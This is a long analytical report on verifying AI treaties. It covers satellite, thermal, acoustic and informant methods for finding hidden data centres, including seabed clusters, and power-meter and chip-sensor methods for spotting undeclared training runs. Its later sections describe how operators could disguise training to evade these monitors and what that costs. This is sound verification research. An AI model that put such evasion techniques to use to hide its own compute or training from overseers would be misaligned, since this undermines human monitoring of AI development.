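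The buildings labelled as ordinary in a test can be mislabelled too, because some may be data centres that nobody has identified. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) addresses the same problem in public records. It describes a program trained on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware or workloads, which treats the remaining facilities as unknown rather than non-AI. The study presents the result as a screen for groups of sites where AI is more common, not as a way to determine whether a particular site does AI work.

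A larger test of automatic recognition gives less impressive results. For *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) compared seven AI models on 18,756 satellite image tiles of infrastructure from seven continents. Other researchers had already trained the models on satellite images or ordinary photographs. The tiles come from the European Sentinel satellites, whose images are free, and each covers 600 by 600 metres at a resolution of 10 metres.

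Data centres were among the easiest of the ten reported classes to identify, with an F1 score of 77.6%. F1 combines the share of real data centres that a model finds with the share of its data-centre labels that are correct. A model that scored 77.6% on both would miss more than a fifth of the data centres, and more than a fifth of its data-centre labels would be wrong.

This is a reasonable score for coarse images, in which a 2,000-square-metre building covers only about 20 pixels. But the models had to tell data centres from airports, railway stations, power plants and other infrastructure. The test had no class for ordinary warehouses, shops or factories, which are mostly what a search for hidden sites would encounter. Its labels come from the volunteer-edited map OpenStreetMap, so these were known sites as well.

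Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not how small a detectable facility could be. More effort might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than the public. The 10 MW figure is therefore the lowest in published research, and the actual limit could be lower by perhaps a factor of three.

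### How analysts find and measure sites

Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres is a practical test of what outsiders can find. Its analysts usually read about a site before they look for it in satellite images.

The analysts found a data centre in Mississippi this way. The New York Times had reported that Amazon was building there, so they searched images of Madison County by eye and noticed a large area of newly cleared land with buildings on it. The design of the buildings matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The search worked because the newspaper had narrowed it to one part of the country and because Amazon repeats its designs.

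At close range the analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories may have one of these, but having all three is unusual. The generators are mostly diesel units in a row along the building. In the United States a substation usually looks like a grey slab with metal boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing.

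Permits provide details that images can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists how many it has and their capacity. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's power. Increasingly, backup capacity at the largest AI sites is much smaller than the load, so analysts check the estimate against other evidence. Many local governments in the United States publish these permits online. A monitor looking for an undeclared site in a secretive country would usually have images but no permits.

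To estimate power, Epoch AI first works out how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation for the computing equipment is then:

computing power (MW) = cooling capacity per unit (MW) × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building of Google's Omaha data centre, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling.

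Other estimates are less exact. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model gives. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were 77% to 118% of that figure, partly because it had adjusted the model to fit some of these figures. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site estimated at 10 MW is a range of 7 to 14 MW.

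Larger errors occur when an analyst confuses one kind of equipment with another. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. A monitor would have less information to catch such a mistake at an unknown site.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 the catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The increase suggests that many sites could have been found earlier if analysts had had more time. More than half of the world's AI computing power may still be at sites the catalogue does not list, even though most of the owners are commercial companies with no particular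 reason to hide them.

Epoch AI puts the combined computing load of the 96 data centres in its catalogue at 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 MW each, which is far above the supposed floor. It describes sites below 100 MW as a gap in the catalogue that could add up to a lot of computing power. Its coverage is also mostly American. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. The two counts use different definitions, and announced sites may never open, so the difference doesn't measure how many Chinese sites Epoch AI has missed. But it suggests that a catalogue compiled largely from American news and permits is a poor guide to what the same method would find elsewhere.

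Even very large sites can lack external cooling equipment, the main sign visible from above. Epoch AI notes that New Carlisle, the largest site in the catalogue by power, has none because it cools its chips directly with outside air, as many other Amazon data centres do. A standard Amazon building of this type can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which probably draw well over 10 MW. Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW therefore cannot hold for every design unless his program also recognises buildings by other features. Epoch AI expects this type of cooling to become less workable as chips draw more power in less space, which would make the satellite method more reliable.

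More efficient chips make a training run of a given size harder to detect, because cooling equipment reveals heat, not computation. If the smallest detectable data centre remains 10 MW, the efficiency gain that Epoch AI projects for 2028 would raise the smallest detectable 100-day run from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical about satellite images in its study, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and lists what an analyst can recognise at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The Federation concludes that visible-light images are good for following construction at a known address. It considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even large buildings may look too generic, and to monitoring a site once it operates, because little changes outside.

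Its main case is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Either way, outsiders can use the images to date the work without relying on press releases.

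The Federation's doubt about finding sites ten times larger is hard to reconcile with a 10 MW floor. Clymer's program had to recognise a data centre in a supplied image, while the Federation's analyst was considering a search without a known address. Finding an undeclared site requires such a search, so the Federation's doubts apply directly to the 10,000-chip estimate. However, its study did not include a search, and its description of automated detection as "primarily conceptual" seems too strong, since at least two groups have built and tested such programs.

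Searching from scratch also takes many images. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one pass over the 9.8 million square kilometres of the United States would cost around $150 million, and images sharp enough to count fans cost more. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay these prices, but it still has to choose where to point them. A cheaper approach would use free 10-metre images to spot cleared land and new roofs, then buy sharp images of only those places. This would miss data centres in existing buildings, which the Federation considers an option for smaller facilities.

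### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite images show whether a building has the equipment to cool 10 MW of chips. Thermal images, which record the heat given off by surfaces, can show whether the equipment is running. Wasil and colleagues proposed thermal imaging in 2024 as a particularly promising way to find concealed data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because the chips run constantly. A monitor could compare images from noon and midnight to distinguish such a site from an office that cools down after work.

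The sharpest commercial thermal images have a resolution of about 3.5 metres. The company SatVu launched a satellite with this resolution, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels, enough to show which parts of the roof are warm. A 12-metre container covers only two or three pixels. Small sites are therefore hard to make out in thermal images, much as they are in visible ones.

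SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat from chillers and substations shows when a site goes into operation, often days or weeks before any announcement. It also claims that thermal images can show when only one building on a campus is drawing power. The document is sales material for investors and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is optimistic, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. The basic claim is still plausible, and visible images are bad at showing whether a site is operating. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for further research, though it expects useful signs to be visible at 3.5-metre resolution.

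Thermal images can rule out idle sites and empty shells, but not crypto mines, cold stores or data centres that don't train AI. Heat shows that a building is using megawatts of electricity, and a bitcoin mine does this as steadily as a training cluster. SatVu's own close-up of a working site, in which the active substations stand out, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

Each SatVu scene also covers only 16 square kilometres, so imaging the whole United States once would take about 600,000 scenes. For now, thermal satellites are a way to check an address that another source has supplied.

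### One site among a million buildings

A search from scratch has to cope with the number of innocent buildings, whatever the sensor. If a million buildings could hold a small cluster and one of them does, a 1% false-alarm rate again means about 10,000 false leads. The chance that any particular flagged building is the right one is:

d ÷ (d + N × f)

where d is the probability that the method flags the hidden site, N is the number of innocent buildings and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 90%, N at one million and f at 1%, the answer is about 1 in 11,000. Raising d to 100% hardly changes it. Lowering f helps in direct proportion, and a list with only ten false leads would need a rate of 1 in 100,000.

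Nobody has shown publicly that a satellite method achieves a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, and a small test could not show it. If a program flags none of 300 innocent buildings, the tester can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the program would have to flag none of about 30,000.

Developers of other satellite services have met the same problem. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a program that searches radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the surface of the sea. Half of its training images contained waves, a proportion the developers chose before they knew how often waves appear. They later decided that false alarms were the more serious error and tried to reduce them while still finding at least 80% of real waves. They could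 accept missing the rest partly because newer versions of the program re-examine what older ones missed.

A treaty monitor would find a miss harder to accept, and looking again would help less, because the errors in a search for buildings are not random from one pass to the next. A 1 MW data centre that looks like a hotel in January will still look like one in June, so a second image will produce the same miss. Construction is an exception because the site changes, but it lasts a year or two at most.

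The obvious response is to combine methods. The figures below assume that each method flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of other buildings, and that the methods' errors are independent.

| Methods applied in turn | Innocent buildings still on the list | Chance that the hidden site is still on it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| One | 10,000 | 90% |
| Two | 100 | 81% |
| Three | 1 | 73% |

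Combining two methods would leave inspectors with about 100 addresses, and a one in five chance that the site is not among them. This assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, as the hospital example shows. If 20% of the buildings that pass the satellite test also passed a test of electricity records, 2,000 addresses would remain instead of 100.

The number of data centres also matters, because even a perfect recognition program would return all of them. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the first range probably left out many company-owned and Chinese facilities. It also predates most of the recent building boom, so the present number is very likely higher.

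Newer totals are not broken down by size. According to Bordelon's Princeton University library guide, a commercial database from 451 Research, updated to the first quarter of 2026, lists more than 13,000 data centres of all kinds, including crypto mines. That total is consistent with the older range for sites above 0.1 MW but cannot confirm it.

At 10 MW, there are perhaps one or two thousand genuine data centres. Under an agreement, most would be declared, and a monitor could cross those off and send inspectors to the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes this order, using satellite images and public information to identify suspect sites and then inspections to check them. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections.

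At 1 MW there are somewhere between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres, and satellites cannot reliably distinguish them from the hotels and hospitals around them. Inspectors would need another source, such as a supplier's records or an employee, to know which buildings to visit.

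## A hidden site of 100,000 chips

The 10 MW estimate applies to operators who make no effort to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be ten times as large and probably harder to hide, but a government that wanted one badly enough could pay for active concealment, which means deliberately suppressing the signs that monitors look for.

Koopmanschap and Barten also rated their detection methods against an operator trying to hide its site. They judged that satellites, aircraft and electricity records would only partly work at 100,000 chips and would fail at 10,000. By these ratings, concealment raises the smallest detectable size about tenfold, much as decoupling does for nuclear tests. Scientists have measured decoupling in real explosions, but the ratings are the two researchers' judgement, and they describe active concealment as under-investigated. They conclude that monitors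 cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

They also give a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that a thorough effort to trace the world's AI chips to their owners would leave about a million unaccounted for, so no hidden cluster could be bigger than that. This site needs only a tenth of that number, so the bound does not rule it out.

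### A cluster on the seabed

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked out what each kind of sensor would detect if a state put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Small underwater data centres already exist as sealed capsules that release their heat into the seawater and connect to shore by a cable for power and data. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers that drew 240 kW. A partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

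Teague and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. The load per chip is higher than the 1 kW assumed earlier because they allow for a large network and denser chips than the H100. Nobody has built anything close to this size underwater, so their detection figures are calculated rather than measured, and they describe them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

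A data center on the seabed is hard to detect because the water hides the building, the cooling equipment and the warm roof. The remaining signs are heat in the water, noise, and people installing and repairing the equipment.

### Heat

To estimate how much the cluster would warm the surface of the sea, Teague and colleagues divide its heat by the amount of water that flows past to carry it away:

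temperature rise (°C) = heat (watts) ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Warming one cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4 million joules. In the open-coast case that is easiest to detect, a cluster 100 metres wide gives off 200 MW, all of its heat stays in the top 10 metres of water, and the current is 0.17 metres per second. The surface then warms by 0.3 °C. The table also gives the result for a faster current and for the study's two sheltered-water cases, where the current is only 0.005 metres per second.

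| Location | Heat | Current | Mixing depth | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open coast, slow current | 200 MW | 0.17 m/s | 10 m | 0.3 °C |
| Open coast, faster current | 200 MW | 0.5 m/s | 10 m | 0.1 °C |
| Sheltered water, well mixed | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 35 m | 0.7 °C |
| Sheltered water in summer | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 10 m | 2.4 °C |

Measured sea surface temperatures vary naturally by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. Coastal currents usually run well above 0.17 metres per second. A thermal satellite might therefore find the cluster in a lake or a sheltered inlet but would probably miss it off an open coast.

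Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km. But the station has a capacity of about 5,900 MW, some 30 to 40 times the cluster's load, and it discharges the water at one point on the surface.

The comparison with natural variation may be a little too pessimistic about detection. A fixed site warms the same patch of sea every day, while many natural fluctuations are temporary, so averaging dozens of images might reveal a difference too small to see in one. However, river outflows and tides also leave steady patterns, and thermal images from Landsat 8, a standard American satellite, have a resolution of 100 metres, so the whole cluster would cover two to nine pixels.

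HotSat-2's images are much sharper, but the satellite records only mid-wave infrared. Teague and colleagues point out that satellites need two longer-wavelength bands to correct for water vapour and measure true sea temperature. A monitor looking for a patch warmer than its surroundings may not need a true temperature, so this objection seems weaker than the one about currents.

### Sound

The transformers that reduce the voltage for the chips hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the mains supply. Teague and colleagues started from standard noise levels for transformers in air, converted them to underwater sound and added up the contributions of all the capsules, which gave 127 to 147 decibels at one metre.

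A listener can detect the hum until it fades below the background noise, which comes mostly from ships and which the analysis puts at an effective 75 decibels. The hum can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels before it becomes undetectable, depending on how loud it is at the source. In shallow water, the loss is roughly 15 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres, which gives a range of 3 km for the quietest estimate of the hum and about 60 km for the loudest. Sound fades faster than this formula predicts over long distances in shallow water, so the analysis uses a working range of 5 to 20 km.

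That range is very uncertain. They put the margin of error for the source's strength at 15 decibels either way, and by their formula a 15-decibel change alters the range tenfold.

Even at 20 km, existing listening networks would be little help. The US Navy's network for tracking submarines can detect faint sounds over hundreds of kilometres, but it relies on a layer of water at depths of roughly 600 to 1,200 metres that carries sound unusually well. Today's underwater data centres are near the coast, in about 35 metres of water. A monitor would probably need sensors inside the host country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from shore.

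Hearing the hum would not identify its source. Ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all produce sound in the same narrow band. A single offshore wind turbine makes about 156 decibels, more than the highest estimate for the entire cluster. One sensor could not narrow down the source, because the monitor would have to check that the source stays in one place, compare its overtones with those of known equipment, and confirm that nobody has declared an installation there.

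A small underwater vehicle with sonar could settle the question by imaging the seabed, and it would need only a few passes to cover 9 hectares. But an alert host would probably notice the vehicle, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to explicitly permit such surveys. They also say that a state that refused to allow seabed microphones or surveys would arouse suspicion. It would, but many states would refuse simply to protect their submarines, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden data centre.

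### Construction and repairs

Satellites that use visible light or radar cannot detect a running cluster under 35 metres of water, because sunlight fades too quickly with depth and radar does not reach submerged objects. They are much more useful during construction. The capsules are pressure vessels, which must be made in specialised shipyards, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards in the world could do this. Laying a 150 MW cable also requires a large cable-laying ship. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable ships could do the job, and as commercial vessels they carry transponders that report their position.

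These counts are rough estimates, but they suggest a search could begin with about 50 ships and shipyards instead of a million buildings. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking all 50 would produce about one false lead for every two searches. This advantage may not last, because according to the study, ordinary factories could one day make the capsules if demand grew.

Construction also offers only a brief chance of detection. A monitor who starts after the cable is in place can only search archived images, where a cable that looks like part of a normal commercial project would not stand out.

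Teague and colleagues think repairs would probably give the site away later. Their main evidence is Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 reported unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour, or about 4,700 in 100 days. Someone has to do many of the common repairs by hand, such as unplugging and reconnecting a network component or cleaning dust from a fibre-optic cable, so ships would have to return to the same spot repeatedly.

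Meta counted interruptions, not repairs, and only some interruptions would require a visit because software can restart a run or move its work to other machines. Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's servers off Orkney failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but those servers had no AI chips and did not train large models. The optical connections that a large training run depends on would probably fail as often in a sealed capsule as on land.

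The likelihood of detection during operation therefore depends on how many failures have to be repaired in person, and no published experiment has measured this for large-scale training in sealed capsules. An operator could reduce these visits by installing spare equipment. Teague and colleagues think this would severely delay the run and add to its cost, making the site pointless for anyone whose main aim was not concealment.

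They think concealment is more likely on land than at sea, because staff can reach the machines and construction attracts less attention than a fleet of specialised ships. They accept that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this.

They did not calculate detection ranges for a site on land, and their figures for the seabed do not apply there. On land the monitor would not have a short list of ships and shipyards to watch. But 100 MW or more of heat would have to escape into the air or nearby water, and the power would have to come from the grid or a large generating plant. Thermal images and electricity records would therefore be more useful than at sea, though Koopmanschap and Barten think even these methods only partly work against an operator trying to hide.

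### Informants and suppliers

A site of 100,000 chips involves many more outsiders than one of 1,000. At the $45,000 per H100-equivalent estimated for Google's Omaha data centre, it would cost about $4.5 billion. The seabed study cites a design that uses 292 network switches for 8,192 chips. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need more than 3,500 switches, and each order would leave a record that an investigator could find.

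The people who build and run the site may be a better source than the invoices. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI checked the background of each of them. The American public did not learn what the project was for until August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had informants inside it. A monitor would want informants like these. A data centre would need far fewer people, though, so the comparison doesn't show how likely this site would be to leak.

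In a simple model, each of the n people who know about the site independently has the same small chance p of informing a monitor. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n.

| People who know | If 1 in 10,000 would inform | If 1 in 1,000 would | If 1 in 100 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
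| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of a leak depends as much on people's willingness to talk as on their number, so rewards and protection for whistleblowers could make up for a small staff. Harsh punishment would make leaks less likely. Many workers would not know what the building was for, which reduces n. A monitor would receive false tips as well as true ones.

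As a site shrinks, human sources probably lose effectiveness more slowly than sensors, provided that some of its researchers are willing to talk. A site with a tenth of the chips gives off a tenth of the heat, but the team that designs the model and writes the training software might be about the same size.

Proposed agreements tend to give these sources less attention than satellites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two would monitor where AI researchers work, although it might be an early sign of a secret project if a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed employers.

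*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with disinformation and noise. It also describes how counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. Human sources could therefore become both more valuable and harder to recruit.

### What Plan A assumes about covert projects

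Some of the most specific public estimates of what a state could hide come from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect.

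Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the Plan A scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters think the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train a military AI.

According to a reader's comment on its follow-up post, *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates in a more detailed analysis that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% (80% confidence interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the range, so it is closer to a worst case than to a central estimate.

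The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the bottom of the range would be 200,000. The forecasters therefore think a competent effort would very probably obtain more than the 100,000 considered here. Applied to the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, the same percentages would give about 20,000 to 280,000. These figures are expert guesses that assume American officials carry out the plan competently.

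After obtaining the chips, the state also has to house and run them unnoticed. According to a reply to the reader's comment, the median of 1.5 million does not yet account for detection. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, because a government could have good reason for suspicion long before it could convince anyone else, as with the 2020 signal at Lop Nur.

Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, quotes what appears to be the plan's estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of success, which requires both staying undetected and progressing fast enough. The chance of detection can't be read directly from this combined figure. A 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of progressing fast enough would together give 7.5%, so the estimate is compatible with a monitor that misses half of all covert projects.

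Much of the forecasters' confidence comes from their view that a hidden project would be slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's stock. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power slows AI progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

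If the project did take a decade, it would be much easier to detect. If each year brings an independent chance of discovery, a 10% annual chance adds up to 65% over ten years, and a 20% chance to 89%. Repeated satellite images may not give independent chances, but staff leave, quarrel and change their minds, and equipment wears out, all of which could create new ones. One participant in the online debate thought most of the chips would fail after about five years, which would force the project to find new ones under a regime that tracks chip production.

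The same participant thought that if governments went further than Plan A and dismantled the chip industry, espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project. The participant also doubted that either country would attempt one, since both would be afraid of advanced AI. Others replied that each country would still gain power by secretly building a more capable system than the agreement allowed. Neither side cited data.

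The reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that China could benefit from a covert project even if it never succeeded, because the agreement would slow American progress in the meantime. But China would get the same benefit by complying with the agreement. The slowdown is a reason for China to sign, and discovery of a hidden site could end both the agreement and the slowdown.

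## A training run inside a declared data centre

The monitor of a declared data centre has to check whether an operator who reports only inference (running finished models for customers) is also training a new model. The AI Futures Project's plan would move every traceable chip into inspected buildings, so it would depend on catching undeclared training there.

### A rhythm in the power supply

In synchronous training, the chips work in lockstep, and their power draw rises and falls with each cycle of calculation and communication. Based on published measurements, Kimpson and colleagues assume that calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, that there are 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, and that power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. The power draw of a 90 MW run would therefore rise and fall by about 27 MW roughly once a second.

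*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of what grid operators can observe, describes the cycle a little differently, with a brief spike in power when traffic saturates the network. The wave has a different shape in the two accounts, but it repeats regularly in both, which is all a detector needs.

During inference, servers process separate batches of requests without waiting for each other, so their power draw doesn't rise and fall together. Each server also draws more power while processing a prompt than while generating the answer, which adds irregular fluctuations as requests arrive.

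Some measurements from working data centres support this picture. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an earlier study of cloud servers found that training leaves about 3% of power capacity spare, because all the machines peak together, while inference leaves about 21%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Meta's report that power use fluctuated by "tens of megawatts" during the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The 16,384 chips drew about 16 to 21 MW, at 1 to 1.3 kW each, so those fluctuations probably happened when almost the whole run stopped or started. The fluctuation in an ordinary cycle would have been nearer 5 MW.

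### A meter on the supply cable

In their facility-level study, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use of one. In each simulation, one large job took 90% of the computing load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model) shared the other 10%. The large job was a training run in half of the simulations and inference in the rest, and the method had to distinguish the two using five minutes of readings.

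The obvious test looks for a sharp peak at one frequency, but real training does not keep perfect time. Every cycle waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. It works in three steps:

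1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies while changing frequency as little as possible.

The score of a path is:

score = (sum of the strengths along the path − one penalty point for each step of frequency) ÷ number of frames

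A training run scores high because it produces one bright line through the whole recording. Inference produces scattered bright spots, and each jump a path makes to connect them lowers its score. One inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

With small and moderate drift, the tracker caught all 200 undisguised runs, and at the largest drift tested it caught 96%. The test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with small drift and 23% with moderate drift. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on 2 of 200 simulated inference recordings passing the threshold, and a true rate of 3% would be quite compatible with that.

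A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second the detection rate fell to 33%, so a utility's monthly billing totals would be useless for detection.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to hide training, at 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. The most effective strategy they found, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of five-minute recordings. A monitor that added up the evidence over a day still caught 87% of 200 runs that used this strategy, and raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 days without training.

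Of the 26 runs that went undetected for the whole day, 25 would have gone undetected by this test however long it lasted. Detection also depended strongly on each run's rhythm, which the simulation drew at random. The 87% detection rate is an average over those draws, and the rate against a well-prepared operator could be lower.

Hiding a training run also takes extra compute. In small-scale training, the strategy that evaded detection best needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another strategy needed 267% more, and the monitor caught every run that used it within six hours. With 93% or 267% more compute, a run that would normally take 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ or 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also last longer or occupy more chips, which would give the monitor more data.

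These penalties come from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens. That training took about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the European Commission's formula, more than a hundred million times less than a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the penalty is the same at full scale, and they tried only a limited number of strategies. An operator with more time and money might find one with a smaller penalty.

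### Sensors on individual chips

A meter at the building's supply measures thousands of chips at once. Three other studies measured single chips or small groups and, unlike the facility study, used real recordings.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most useful signal was a brief drop in power at the end of each training cycle, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip draws less power then because the update mostly moves data through memory.

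They also recorded training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at the parameter update raised the rate for the fourth to 98% or more. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

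*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. Across nine chip models and 1,404 runs, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The 43% to 87% detection rate that other researchers quote for disguised training comes from an extreme test, in which the evader had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a disguise new to the classifier. The detection rate was at least 99.6% for training spread over up to eight chips, because traffic between the chips gave the classifier more information.

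That result is encouraging, since every large run uses many chips. But the readings come from software that the operator controls, so the operator could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs chips that can prove their readings are genuine, and such chips don't exist yet. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

The newest study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), recorded the work that the operator had declared, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, instead of teaching the detector what training looks like. On one H200 GPU (graphics processing unit), the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

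The monitor's weak point is the recording of declared work. If the inspectors leave out some of the operator's legitimate work, the monitor goes off constantly. In one test it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The inspectors at least know then that something is wrong, but if training contaminates the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson suggests periodically testing the monitor with known training, though this does not expose every kind of contamination. His experiment also used only one small model, whereas a commercial site may serve dozens that change every few weeks.

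If each of a site's 100,000 chips had a probe that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor would do better to put probes on a random sample of chips. A run that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days needs about 3,300 chips, and a sample of 100 would have a 97% chance of including at least one chip in the run. The 100 probes would raise about 11 false alarms an hour, but most would be brief, while a probe on a chip in the run would be in alarm nearly all the time. The monitor would have to choose the chips itself and change them without warning.

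### How small a run can the meter find?

At a known site, whether a training run can be detected depends on its share of the metered load. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several shares but did not look for the exact minimum detectable share. The table applies the simulated shares to a site with 100 MW of AI load, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Run's share of the load | Power | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Result in the simulations |
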